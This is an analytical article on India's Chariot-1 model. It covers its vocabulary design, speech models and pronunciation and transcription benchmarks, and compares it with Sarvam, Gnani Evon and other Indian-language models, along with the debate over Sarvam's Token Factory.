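The model can change groups, but software that picks the most likely group and then the most likely token within it can miss the most likely token overall. Suppose that after मैं the model gives the Hindi group a probability of 0.6 and the English group 0.4. The most likely Hindi token has a probability of 0.2 within its group, and "meeting" has 0.7 within the English group. Multiplying the group and token probabilities gives the Hindi token 0.12 overall and "meeting" 0.28. Software that picks the group first would write the Hindi token, even though "meeting" is more than twice as likely.

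This is why *Fast and Simple Mixture of Softmaxes with BPE and Hybrid-LightRNN* warns that hierarchical softmax still needs the whole vocabulary once training is over. In practice, there are ways around this. If the software draws a group at random according to its probability, then draws a token from that group in the same way, "meeting" comes up 28% of the time, as it would with a full softmax. To find the most likely token, the software can stop once its best candidate is more probable than any unopened group as a whole. If the Hindi group has a probability of 0.95 and its best token has a probability of 0.3 within the group, that token's overall probability is 0.285, while no other group can exceed 0.05. In the harder case above, the software would open both groups and still do less than a fifth of the full scoring.

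Hindi in Latin letters is also awkward to group by language, because some tokens belong to both Hindi and English. For example, "do" is an English verb and the usual romanised spelling of the Hindi word for "two", so it belongs in two groups. If groups follow scripts instead, a romanised Hindi message can stay in the Latin group throughout.

The main risk for users is that the model avoids English words where people would naturally use them. *ChiEngMixBench* tests for a similar preference in discussions of AI and computing, using 1,167 pairs of Chinese texts that differ in a single term. A Hindi-English version would be a useful test of Chariot's model.

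### Digits and commas

Every language needs digits, commas, brackets and line breaks, so these tokens do not belong to any one language group. Chariot could handle them in several ways.

It could copy the shared tokens into every group. A hundred of them would need only 1,100 entries, but "7" would then have 11 probabilities, and its true probability would be their sum. The software would also have to select which copy to train each time a 7 appears, probably based on the surrounding words.

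It could give them their own group, but then every comma would require a switch to that group and back. Nine Indian scripts, the Latin script and a shared group would account for the 11 groups, but so would one group each for English and the ten Indian languages.

The best solution may be the short list from adaptive softmax. Suppose the model always scores 2,000 shared tokens and divides the other 218,000 among the 11 groups. If the next token is in a group, the last step takes 44.7 million multiplications instead of 41.0 million, but if it is on the list, training doesn't have to score any group. When a fifth of the text is listed tokens, the average falls to 36.6 million, so handling punctuation properly would also reduce computation.

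### Can groups work with a shared alphabet?

Dividing the vocabulary into language groups works against IndicShift, which lets languages share entries. If Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Odia each had a copy of *nām* ("name") in their own group, the word would again take up four vocabulary entries, and what the model learned about one copy would no longer carry over directly to the others.

*Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies* (Chung, Garrette and colleagues, 2020) seeks a balance between sharing word pieces across languages and giving languages their own. It sorts languages into clusters automatically, builds a vocabulary for each cluster and combines the vocabularies. This raised scores on three multilingual tests, including by 2.9 points in question answering, without a larger model or more data. Chariot's equivalent might be one group for the northern languages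 and another for the Dravidian ones, but that would leave nine groups to explain.

Tokens can also be grouped by frequency instead of language. *Hierarchical Softmax for End-to-End Low-resource Multilingual Speech Recognition* (2022) arranges tokens with a Huffman code, which gives frequent tokens shorter paths through the tree. This method made fewer character errors than an ordinary softmax in each of three language families and when trained on all 15 languages together. That is encouraging for quality, although a speech recogniser, unlike a text model, has a recording to guide it. Grouping by frequency would leave shared entries intact, but the model would have to predict a new group at almost every token, whereas the language often stays the same for a whole page.

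Chariot could also let the groups overlap by storing the entry for *nām* once and including it in the lists for all four languages, which would still share its parameters. If IndicShift uses script markers, a Bengali marker could select the Bengali list as well as the script, and that list would apply until the script changed. But "meeting" in a Hindi sentence would then need a marker before and after it, so code-mixed text would take more tokens.

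## The speech models

Faisal describes Chariot-1 TTS, which generates speech from text, as having the same architecture as the recogniser, Chariot-1-ASR Realtime, which transcribes speech. One architecture can do both jobs because, once software has turned sound into tokens, a model can predict them in much the same way as it predicts text.

### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a long series of measurements of air pressure, often 24,000 a second. Predicting them one at a time would take far too much computation, so developers first train a neural codec, a separate program that compresses the audio:

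1. The encoder cuts the recording into short frames, perhaps 50 a second, and describes each one with a list of numbers.
2. The quantiser finds the most similar list in a fixed table, the codebook, and keeps only the number of that entry.
3. The decoder turns a sequence of entry numbers back into sound.

The entry numbers are the audio tokens. With 1,024 entries in the codebook, each token takes ten bits, so a second of speech shrinks from 384,000 bits (24,000 measurements of 16 bits each) to 500 bits.

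Compression this heavy loses detail, such as breath and the exact timbre of a voice. Many codecs recover some of it by using a second codebook to approximate the difference between the original list and the chosen entry. Suppose the list for a frame is (0.9, 0.2) and the nearest entry is (1.0, 0.0). The difference is (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook contains (−0.1, 0.1), adding the two entries gives (0.9, 0.1), which is much closer to the original. Further codebooks can reduce the remaining difference.

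The developer adds the audio tokens to the model's vocabulary. To teach the model to speak, the training software shows it a transcript, a marker that means "now say this", and then the audio tokens of the matching recording. To teach it to transcribe, the software puts the audio first and the transcript last. The penalty is −log *p* in both cases, as in any language model. Every transcribed recording can therefore be used to teach both tasks, which helps in a language like Odia that has few such recordings.

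The main drawback of audio tokens is that they make sequences much longer. A ten-second sentence of 25 words might be 40 text tokens, but at 50 frames per second it is 500 audio tokens with one codebook and 4,000 with eight. A model that speaks live also has to produce all 50 frames every second, or the voice will stutter. Developers therefore use fewer frames per second, or have the model predict all the tokens for a frame together.

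Audio tokens for transcription only need to capture the words someone said, while tokens for generating speech must also capture pitch, rhythm and timbre. Many speech recognisers avoid audio tokens and pass the encoder's lists of numbers straight to the part that generates text, so nothing is lost to rounding. *Indic-Transcribe-core*, an open recogniser for 25 languages, uses this more conventional design. It has 811 million parameters to process audio and 419 million to produce text, and it can't generate speech.

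### One architecture, but how many models?

Faisal says Chariot combines text generation, speech generation and speech recognition in one system instead of three separate models. But the ministry's statement, as carried by IANS, lists the language model and the text-to-speech model separately. Chariot's October press release, in Odisha Diary, describes the recogniser as "built on the Chariot-1 foundation speech model", which suggests that Chariot adapted a common speech model to each speech task.

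These accounts are easier to reconcile if "architecture" means only the design, because two models can have the same layers and training method without sharing any trained parameters. Chariot most likely uses a language model for text and a second model of similar design for speech. It was developing an eight-billion-parameter speech model with NVIDIA's software, which supports this because that size matches none of the three language models. That speech model may have been an earlier version, though, so a single model for everything remains possible.

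The difference would matter most on phones. With one set of parameters, an app could listen, work out an answer and speak it without loading a second model. A separate speech model of eight billion parameters would need 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than most phones have.

Chariot's use of audio tokens is an inference. They are the usual way to handle text, speech and recognition in one architecture, but neither Faisal nor IANS mentions a codec, tokens per second or hours of training audio.

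### Dates, prices and phone numbers

The only published score for Chariot-1 TTS is from the Async TTS Pronunciation Benchmark. Faisal reports that the team claims over 97% "verbalisation accuracy" on it, and that the test has 1,029 sentences containing 2,251 pieces of non-standard text in 42 categories.

Non-standard text is anything that people write differently from how they say it. Async's *How Accurately Do Commercial Streaming Text-To-Speech Models Pronounce Non-Standard Text?* includes examples such as "03/15/2024", which a model should read as "March fifteenth", and "$4.99", which should become "four dollars ninety-nine". It also lists phone numbers and web addresses. Abbreviations are a similar problem, because "Dr." is "doctor" before a name and "drive" after one.

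Mistakes of this kind are serious because they can be hard to notice. If a bank's phone service misreads one digit of a payment, the caller hears the wrong amount in a fluent, confident voice. The service's operator may not notice either, since the audio plays normally and no error message appears.

For the test, Async sends each sentence to a speech model's streaming interface without cleaning up the text first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, transcribes the resulting audio and marks every item against a rulebook for its category. Async then calculates a unit-level score, which is the share of items the speech model read correctly, and a sentence-level score, which is the share of sentences with no mistakes.

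Chariot's 97% is probably the unit-level score, because Faisal gives the number of items next to it. That would mean up to about 68 mistakes in 2,251 items. Sentences in the test have 2.2 items on average, so if the mistakes were spread at random, about 94% of sentences would have none. If 97% is instead the sentence-level score, at most 31 sentences contain a mistake, which would be a better result.

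Some of the mistakes may not be real. Async had linguists check about 300 of Gemini's decisions, each on one sentence read by one model, and they overturned around 2.5%. In every overturned case, Gemini had been too strict. For example, it rejected "two hundred twelve" for the area code 212, which a linguist accepted as common usage. At the same rate, Gemini would wrongly fail about 26 of the 1,029 sentences, so a score near 97% may reflect Gemini's strictness as much as the model's pronunciation.

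Async counts 31 categories, while Faisal has 42. The numbers of sentences and items agree with Async's rounded figures of "1,000+" and "2,200+", which makes it less likely that Chariot used a later, larger version. A simpler explanation is that Async leaves categories with fewer than 30 items out of its detailed results, and eleven such categories would account for the difference.

### A test by a competitor, in English

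Async, which sells text-to-speech, reports that its own model, Async Flash v1.0, came first on both scores (Async, 2025). The release is dated 22 April 2025 but describes the voice market of 2026, so the year is probably a misprint. Async has published the sentences, the audio and every judgement, so anyone can check its comparison of the four models.

That openness doesn't extend to Chariot's result. Faisal attributes the 97% to the team, so Chariot presumably ran the test itself, and nobody has reported that it published the audio. It may also have used a different judge, since Async has named two. Async's announcement lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with humans just over 90% of the time, while its later page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed 97% of the time. Chariot might also have cleaned up the text before the model read it, which Async's rules forbid because live services rarely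 have time for it. A developer can also train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. There is no sign that Chariot did any of this, but an outside run would rule it out.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* describes a similar benchmark, also judged by a Gemini model, on which the best system read only 65.7% of the English items correctly. Its items include "CRISPR", which people say as a word although it looks like initials, and formulas such as Δ*G* = Δ*H* − *T*Δ*S*. The gap of more than 30 points between that score and Chariot's is more likely to come from easier sentences or a more generous judge in Chariot's test, although Chariot's model may well be better than those systems.

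The most serious limitation for an Indian model is language. All the examples on Async's page are in English, and its announcement describes other languages as a future addition. The 97% therefore covers only English, which is one of Chariot-1 TTS's 11 languages and the one where foreign competitors are strongest.

English results are a poor guide to results in the other ten languages. English numbers such as "thirty-five", "forty-five" and "fifty-five" follow a regular pattern, but the Hindi words are *paintīs*, *paintālīs* and *pachpan*, and speakers have to memorise nearly every number up to 100. Hindi also has single words for one and a half (*ḍeṛh*) and two and a half (*ḍhāī*). Indians write 150,000 rupees as ₹1,50,000 and say "one lakh fifty thousand". They also put the day before the month, so 03/04/2025 is 3 April, but Async would read it the American way, as 4 March.

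*TTS Robustness Benchmark* provides test sentences in English and the same ten Indian languages as Chariot, with seven categories of difficult text. It scores models by character error rate, the share of characters that are wrong when the speech is turned back into text. Chariot's developers have not reported a result on it.

A low error rate of that kind would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that people get the right information. *SP-MCQA* describes a test in which people listen to synthetic news passages and answer multiple-choice questions about them. Leading models failed to convey key facts even when their word error rates were low. If one number is wrong in a 100-word news item, the error rate is only 1%, but that number may be the only thing the listener wanted to know.

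### How natural does it sound?

Async's test measures whether a model reads text such as phone numbers correctly, but not how good the voice sounds, so a flat, robotic voice could score 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* separates pronunciation from voice quality for this reason. In its pronunciation test, people check whether each model reads difficult passages correctly. In a separate "arena", listeners vote for which of two voices they prefer.

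Even one company's results can differ between tests. Async's model won the company's own pronunciation test, but Async reports a rating of 1514 in listener votes, against 1598 for ElevenLabs, an American company known for realistic voices. These are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The expected share of votes for the higher-rated voice is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400)), so a difference of 84 points means listeners would prefer ElevenLabs about 62% of the time.

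Indian speech models can do well in such votes. In a June 2026 ranking by Voice Arena (2026), Sarvam's Bulbul V3 came third, ahead of models from OpenAI and Microsoft. It appeared in only 2,473 comparisons, while the leading models had over 12,000, so its margin of error is more than twice as wide. Nearly 40% of all comparisons ended without a clear winner, which suggests that the best voices are now hard to tell apart on ordinary sentences.

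No listener votes for Chariot-1 TTS have been reported. Such votes, ideally with recordings of real people among the voices, would be the natural way to test whether the model meets Gan AI's 2025 goal of "superhuman" speech. Its pronunciation score doesn't show that it does, because a careful human reader would probably do at least as well on dates and prices.

### The recogniser

In the press release of 22 October 2026, Chariot claims that Chariot-1-ASR Realtime is more accurate than every rival it tested, including systems that receive the whole recording before they start transcribing. The headline names Google and ElevenLabs and calls the other rivals "global".

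There is little public evidence for this bold claim. Neither the opening of the release nor the November coverage includes an error rate or names a test set. It's also unclear whether Chariot compared its recogniser with Indian ones, which may be harder to beat. "Global rivals" could include Sarvam and Gnani, but the phrase more naturally describes foreign companies.

### Counting wrong words

Claims about transcription accuracy usually rest on word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. Software then lines up the model's transcript with that reference and counts three kinds of mistake:

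word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose somebody says "please send three thousand rupees to my mother's account today", and the model transcribes it as "please send thirty thousand rupees to mother's account today please". The model has substituted "thirty" for "three", left out "my" and added a second "please". That is three mistakes for ten spoken words, an error rate of 30%.

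The formula gives all three errors the same weight, although one would make a payment ten times too large and the other two are harmless. This can hide important differences between models. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 English workplace recordings with 1,482 values that have to be exactly right, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two well-known open models both had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87% of the values and the other 79%.

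Many words in Indian languages also have more than one accepted spelling. A transcript of Hindi speech might write the English word "use" as "use", यूज़ or यूज. If the reference has one spelling and the model writes another, the ordinary formula wrongly counts a mistake. A perfect transcript of a ten-word sentence with two such words could have a 20% error rate.

The Indian media company Josh Talks (2026) built the Voice of India benchmark with AI4Bharat. It uses an "orthographically informed" word error rate, which accepts every valid spelling. Mitesh Khapra of AI4Bharat, quoted in Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report*, says the researchers listed these spellings by hand. This rate is normally lower than the ordinary word error rate for the same transcripts, so the two are not comparable.

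Formatting causes similar problems because "₹500" and "five hundred rupees" are both correct but don't match word for word. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Audio* reports results in three styles, including one for mixed-language text, and compares the model with OpenAI and Google systems in each. A company that reports a single number has to choose one style, usually one that its own model has learned to write in but rival models may not have.

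### Why live transcription is harder

A system that works from a full recording can use what comes after a word to identify it, but a live system has to choose the word sooner. For example, in Hindi, *chāy kī pattī* means "tea leaves" and *chāy ki kŏfī* means "tea or coffee". In fast speech, की (*kī*) and कि (*ki*) sound almost the same, and only the next word shows which one to write.

The live system can wait for more words before it outputs text. At 150 words a minute, waiting for two more words delays the text by an average of 0.8 seconds. That is acceptable for subtitles but awkward for a voice assistant, which also has to generate a reply. The system can instead show a provisional word and correct it later, but software that has already acted on that word can't always undo the action.

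Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe writes easy words quickly and waits longer for hard ones, according to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026). Meta acknowledges that a longer wait makes the transcript more accurate.

Live systems also start with no information about the speaker's accent or the background noise, whereas a system with the full recording can use the last minute to interpret the first. They have to detect when the speaker has finished, too, and a pause for thought can sound like the end of a sentence.

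Chariot's claim to beat systems that use the full recording is still plausible for Indian languages, because those systems still make many errors. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* reports a word error rate of about 22% for the company's June 2025 model on IndicVoices, a large collection of everyday Indian speech, and says that this beat the leading competitors. If a newer model with better training data had an error rate of 18% on the same recordings when given the full recording, and working live raised that by a tenth, its rate would be 19.8%, still lower than 22%. In English, where the best systems make far fewer mistakes, the disadvantage of working live would be harder to overcome.

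The result is more impressive if the delay is short, but the delay has not been reported. A system that waits three seconds before writing has most of the context a full recording would provide.

### Everyone is first

Several companies made similar claims in 2026:

| System | Claim | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gnani Prisma v2.5 (June) | More accurate than Sarvam and ElevenLabs on Indian speech | 12 in the training data |
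| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe (September) | First on the Artificial Analysis streaming leaderboard | 25 validated, five of them Indian |
| Chariot-1-ASR Realtime (October) | More accurate than every rival tested, live or not | Ten Indian languages |
| Murf Finch | First among streaming models on Voice of India | 11 |

Gnani bases much of its case for Prisma v2.5 on the amount of training data. Business Today's *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5, claims better accuracy than Sarvam, ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the company trained the model on 14 million hours of its own recordings, including regional dialects, background noise and switching between languages. That is about 1,600 years of speech, so people can't have transcribed more than a small part of it by hand. Most of the transcripts, if there are any, must come from other software. *Gnani Vachana*, the page for a related Gnani service,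 gives the same number of hours and says that customers can use the models only through Gnani's servers.

All four claims could be true, because they are based on different comparisons. Muse's leaderboard is not specifically about Indian speech. Murf's claim covers only streaming models, which excludes Indic-Transcribe-core, whose model card reports scores on Voice of India but lists no support for streaming. Chariot and Gnani each chose which models to compare theirs with. Rankings can also change within a month of a company's announcement.

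The recordings matter as much as the opponents. Suppose two systems have these word error rates:

| | Studio recordings | Phone calls | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| System B | 12% | 22% | 17% |

System B wins on phone calls and on the unweighted average, but System A wins 12.4% to 14% if studio recordings make up four-fifths of the test. Each company could therefore publish an honest chart that ranks its own product first.

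The effect is common. Adalat AI's *Vividh-ASR* examines the bias towards studio speech in Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, for Hindi and Malayalam. Adalat AI, which makes transcription software for Indian courts, retrained a version with 244 million parameters and got a lower overall error rate than public models up to six times its size. If a change in training can make up for that much size, training on recordings similar to the test gives a developer a large advantage.

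### Has anyone else tested Chariot?

A shared test takes most of these choices away from the companies. The best candidate for Indian speech is Voice of India, which covers 15 languages. Its paper, *Voice of India* (2026), compares 14 systems, including models from Sarvam, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and ElevenLabs. Each system runs with its default settings and only in languages it supports.

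Chariot is not among the 14, since the paper appeared in April and Chariot announced its recogniser in October. None of the coverage of Chariot mentions a later entry. Prisma, Muse Voice Transcribe and Finch are also missing, so the paper can't be used to compare the four. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that in August AI4Bharat and Josh Talks expanded Voice of India into a platform that also evaluates language models and document processing. Chariot could submit both its recogniser and its language model there.

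One of the 14 systems in the benchmark, Indic Conformer, comes from AI4Bharat itself, so the benchmark isn't perfectly neutral, but it is much more independent than a comparison in a company's own press release. Testing Chariot on it would also show how well the model's Hindi recognition works for speakers of Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which a ten-language average can't. The paper includes speech in both languages, and when a system has no setting for them, the researchers test it as if the speaker were using Hindi. More than 66 million people in the census's Hindi group speak one of the two.

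## How Chariot-1 compares with other Indian-language models

Chariot-1 is not India's first home-grown foundation model, although the headline of Faisal's article says it is. It is also not the first built from scratch under the IndiaAI Mission, which is the narrower claim in the article's text.

The broad version is false because Sarvam AI released Sarvam-1, a 2-billion-parameter model, in 2024. Sarvam trained it from scratch in English and the same ten Indian languages that Chariot-1 TTS speaks. Krutrim, from the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, has an even earlier claim. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) calls it India's very first home-grown language model and says its developers trained it from scratch on Indian data. Krutrim understands about 22 Indian languages and can write in ten.

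Sarvam 105B disproves the narrow version, but Sarvam-1 doesn't, because it came out before the Mission had selected any teams. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the company trained Sarvam 105B from scratch with GPU access that the Mission subsidised, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). Sarvam launched the model in February 2026, nine months before Chariot-1.

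The mistake probably comes from the ministry's statement. According to IANS, the ministry described Chariot as one of the first four teams that the Mission selected, which refers to the order of selection, not release.

### Sarvam's and BharatGen's models

*From Proposals to Products*, Sachdeva's policy review for the Indian think tank IMPRI, lists three text models that teams had launched under the Mission by February 2026. All three are mixtures of experts. Two of them are Sarvam 30B, which has 32 billion parameters and supports 22 Indian languages, and Sarvam 105B, which has 106 billion parameters and which Sarvam optimised for reasoning. Sachdeva describes both as open-source but doesn't name a licence or give their active parameter counts.

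Sarvam 105B scored 90.6 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 81.7 on its harder successor, MMLU Pro. It scored 98.6 on Math500, a set of competition problems, and 71.7 on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6. These scores appear to come from Sarvam itself. They are good for the model's size, but all four tests are in English, so they don't measure how well it writes Tamil.

The review's only figure for Indian languages is that Sarvam's models were preferred over competing models about 90% of the time. Sachdeva doesn't identify the judges or the competitors. The choice of competitors matters because a 90% rate would be remarkable against the best American models but not against a small model from 2024.

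The third model, Param2, comes from BharatGen, the consortium led by IIT Bombay. It has 17 billion parameters and supports 22 Indian languages. BharatGen treats it as a step towards a "mother model" with a trillion parameters. Param2 has 1.6 times as many parameters as Chariot's largest model, which makes it the closest of the three in total size. The review includes no scores for Param2.

### The two releases of early November

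Three weeks before Chariot's launch, the Mission released Soket's EKA-1 and ZenteiQ's Dhīr. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes EKA-1 as an open, sparse hybrid language model for mathematics, code, reasoning and agentic work. The model covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages and English. "Sparse" normally refers to a mixture of experts. "Hybrid" usually means that some layers replace attention with a method that compresses the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory.

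It is less clear whom EKA-1 is for. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, says the company tailored it to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity, a much narrower purpose than the official description suggests. The announcement doesn't give the model's size.

Dhīr comes in two versions, 2B and 5B, presumably named for their parameter counts in billions. ZenteiQ designed them to work without an internet connection, including on phones, and to answer from documents the user supplies. Dhīr's customers would be government offices, factories and military units with poor connectivity or sensitive files. On paper, Dhīr 2B is therefore a direct rival to Chariot's 1.7-billion-parameter version. IANS doesn't list the languages Dhīr supports.

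### Gnani's Evon, which started as an NVIDIA model

Gnani.ai's Evon v3.3 comes closest to Chariot's largest model in the amount of computation it needs. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, it has 31.75 billion parameters and uses 3.31 billion of them per token, compared with Chariot's four billion. It handles English and all ten of Chariot's Indian languages except Odia and Punjabi. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

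Gnani did not train Evon from scratch. It started from Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from NVIDIA, and after adding Indian entries to the vocabulary it continued in four stages:

1. It trained only the new entries, on about three billion tokens, nine-tenths of them in Indian languages.
2. It trained the whole model on English and Indian text.
3. It taught the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers.
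4. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

During the first stage, the old vocabulary entries were supposed to stay fixed, but a standard setting that gradually shrinks parameters changed them by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of picking the most sensible of four continuations, fell to 34%, compared with 79% for NVIDIA's original and 25% for guessing. Gnani fixed the problem by restoring the old entries after every step. A company that trains from scratch, like Chariot, doesn't have to protect an earlier model's knowledge, but it has to teach its model English, mathematics and code from nothing.

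The last stage, reinforcement learning, improved Evon's mathematics, science and instruction following, but it also raised the share of Indian-language reading questions that Evon answered in English from 8.7% to 91.7%. The rewards didn't require an answer in the language of the question.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model attempts a Hindi problem four times, twice in English and twice in Hindi. Both English answers are right and one of the Hindi answers is wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. Training encourages answers above the average and discourages those below it. Each English answer is 0.25 above the average, while one Hindi answer is 0.25 above and the other is 0.75 below. On balance, the model learns to avoid Hindi, even though the rewards depend only on whether the answers are right.

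Evon probably still understood the questions. When it did answer in the right script, it was about twice as accurate as before, but Gnani warns that those answers are not a random sample. In an experimental branch, Gnani restored answers in the user's language by rewarding them.

The released model gained 5.2 points over NVIDIA's original on a combined score for Indian languages and lost 1.7 in English. The experimental branch gained 14.6 in Indian languages and lost 5.4 in English, which makes it the better model for a Hindi speaker, but Gnani hasn't released it.

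### The models in one table

"Not announced" means the detail is missing from the launch coverage of Chariot-1. A dash means it is missing from the accounts above, though it may be in the developer's model card.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Indian languages | Starting point | Licence | Text scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chariot-1, largest | 10.7 | 4 | Not announced | From scratch | Not announced | Not announced |
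| Chariot-1, two smaller | 1.7 and 0.745 | Not announced | Not announced | From scratch | Not announced | Not announced |
| Sarvam-1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | From scratch | — | Sarvam's own |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 | — | 22 | — | Open-source, licence not named | — |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 | — | — | From scratch | Open-source, licence not named | Apparently Sarvam's own, mostly on English tests |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 | — | 22 | — | — | — |
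| Soket EKA-1 | — | — | 22 | — | "Open", licence not named | — |
| ZenteiQ Dhīr 2B and 5B | 2 and 5 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Gnani Evon v3.3 | 31.75 | 3.31 | 8 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano | Apache 2.0 | Gnani's own |

None of the scores in the table is known to come from an independent tester.

### Which comparisons are fair?

Comparing Chariot-1 with Sarvam 105B would be unfair because Sarvam's model has ten times as many parameters as the largest version of Chariot-1. At 16 bits per parameter, Sarvam's model takes up 212 gigabytes and needs several data-centre GPUs, while Chariot's fits on one good graphics card. A bank with its own servers might reasonably compare the two anyway, since it only wants the best answers for its money. But if Sarvam's model did better, that would be very weak evidence about Chariot's methods.

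Chariot's largest version has four billion active parameters, which puts it among small models. Evon and its parent, Nemotron 3 Nano, do about the same amount of calculation per token, as does Google's open Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters in total and 4 billion active. Comparing Chariot with these models is fair for a service in a data centre, where calculation is a large part of the cost. It is unfair for use on a laptop, because all three have far more parameters in which to store knowledge and so need more memory. Gnani plans an 8-bit version of Evon that takes up 32 gigabytes, while Chariot's model would need 10.7 gigabytes at the same precision.

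For laptop use, Chariot is better compared with dense models that fit in the same memory or less. Developers sometimes estimate the equivalent dense size of a mixture of experts as the square root of total times active parameters. For Chariot's largest version, that is √(10.7 × 4), or about 6.5 billion. The rule is crude, but it suggests that this version should beat good dense models of four billion parameters, unless something went wrong in training, and may struggle against those of eight billion or more.

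The obvious Indian competitors to the two smaller versions are Sarvam-1 and Dhīr 2B. Foreign competitors include Alibaba's Qwen3 series from 2025, which supports the major Indian languages and has models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, almost the same sizes as Chariot's. Alibaba also has newer small models, and Google makes Gemma 4 E2B for phones. A phone maker can use any of these without waiting for Chariot, so the foreign models are the competitors that matter commercially.

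When Sarvam released Sarvam-1 two years ago, it published the model's scores beside those of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the obvious small foreign models at the time. Chariot could produce a similar comparison in an afternoon.

The ministry describes Chariot-1 only as pre-trained, whereas Sarvam 105B and the released Evon have had further training in reasoning. That training can greatly raise a model's mathematics score without adding much knowledge. A fair test would therefore match the models' training stage as well as their size, by comparing either the versions from before reasoning training or the finished assistants, if Chariot has one.

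A fair comparison also has to use the same languages. Suppose Chariot's model scores 60% in each of the eight languages it has in common with Evon, and 50% in Odia and Punjabi. Its average over ten languages is 58%. If Evon scores 59% in each of its eight, it has the higher average, although Chariot's model is ahead in all eight. EKA-1 and Param2 cover 22 languages, so the same problem could make them look worse than Chariot-1.

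### The benchmarks that would decide it

The launch coverage gives no score for Chariot's language model on any Indian-language benchmark. Several suitable benchmarks exist, and two cover almost exactly the languages Chariot does.

MILU, a test from AI4Bharat, is probably the best place to start. It contains about 80,000 multiple-choice questions in English and the ten Indian languages on Chariot's speech list. Many come from regional and state examinations, so they cover local history, law and festivals as well as science and mathematics. Even a model that has only been pre-trained can take the test without having to follow instructions, because the software can count whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

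The test is also large enough to separate similar models. With 4,500 questions in a language and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so a five-point lead would reflect a real difference, though a one-point lead could easily be luck.

But multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model writes. OpenAI's IndQA, from 2025, has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, and a grading model checks each written answer against criteria from Indian experts. It covers English, Hinglish and Chariot's ten languages, so it would also test the mix of Hindi and English that many people type. OpenAI kept questions that were difficult for its own best models, which makes IndQA a poor way to compare OpenAI's models with others but doesn't affect a comparison between Chariot and Sarvam.

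Google's IndicGenBench covers 29 Indian languages and includes translation, summarization and question answering. It would be the natural benchmark to use if Chariot says its model works beyond the ten languages.

In a fourth test, IndicQA, models answer questions about a passage and are scored by F1, which measures how closely the words in their answers match a reference answer. F1 is 2*pr* ÷ (*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and *r* is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. If the reference is "the Godavari river" and the model answers "Godavari", *p* is 1, *r* is one third and F1 is 0.5, or 50 out of 100. Evon scored 60.5 out of 100 on a version of this test that Gnani ran as part of a long-document benchmark.

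Evon's tendency to reply in English would have lowered its word-overlap scores, because an English answer shares almost no words with a Hindi reference, but a multiple-choice test would not have revealed it. Anyone testing Chariot-1 should therefore record the language of each answer separately from its accuracy.

### Why does a subsidised company sell Chinese models?

Chariot-1 arrived during an argument about whether India should fund such models at all. On 16 or 17 November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on GPUs in India and charges customers per token. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, counted eight models on offer, of which six were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

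The timing was unfortunate. On 17 November, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, told a conference in Bengaluru that India risked becoming a "digital colony" if it rented foreign AI. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports both the speech and the opening of Token Factory. Sarvam's prominence made matters worse. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) calls the company the poster child for India's effort to build AI around its own languages and cultures.

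Critics asked why a company with public support was selling Chinese technology. Bordoloi, who mostly defends Sarvam, conceded that public money was, in a way, subsidising GPUs that mainly hosted Chinese models.

Sarvam has replied to this. Kumar wrote that Token Factory runs on GPUs that Sarvam obtained without government support, and that the company used the subsidised ones to train Sarvam 105B. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports that the government paid the subsidy to the cloud providers, so it didn't pass through Sarvam's accounts. Kumar added that about 20 start-ups receive the same kind of help, which includes a 40% discount on computing.

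S. Krishnan backed Sarvam on 25 November, the day before launching Chariot-1. Krishnan saw no misuse of the Mission's support and said AI companies need revenue like anyone else. Krishnan also said that government departments use open-weight models too, because the data then stays in the country. webindia123 quotes Krishnan as relying on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on people's experience of the service, which do not amount to an audit.

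Kumar answers the accusation of misuse well, if the account of the GPUs is accurate. A subsidy for training does leave a company with more of its own money for other hardware, but any grant to a business frees up money in the same way.

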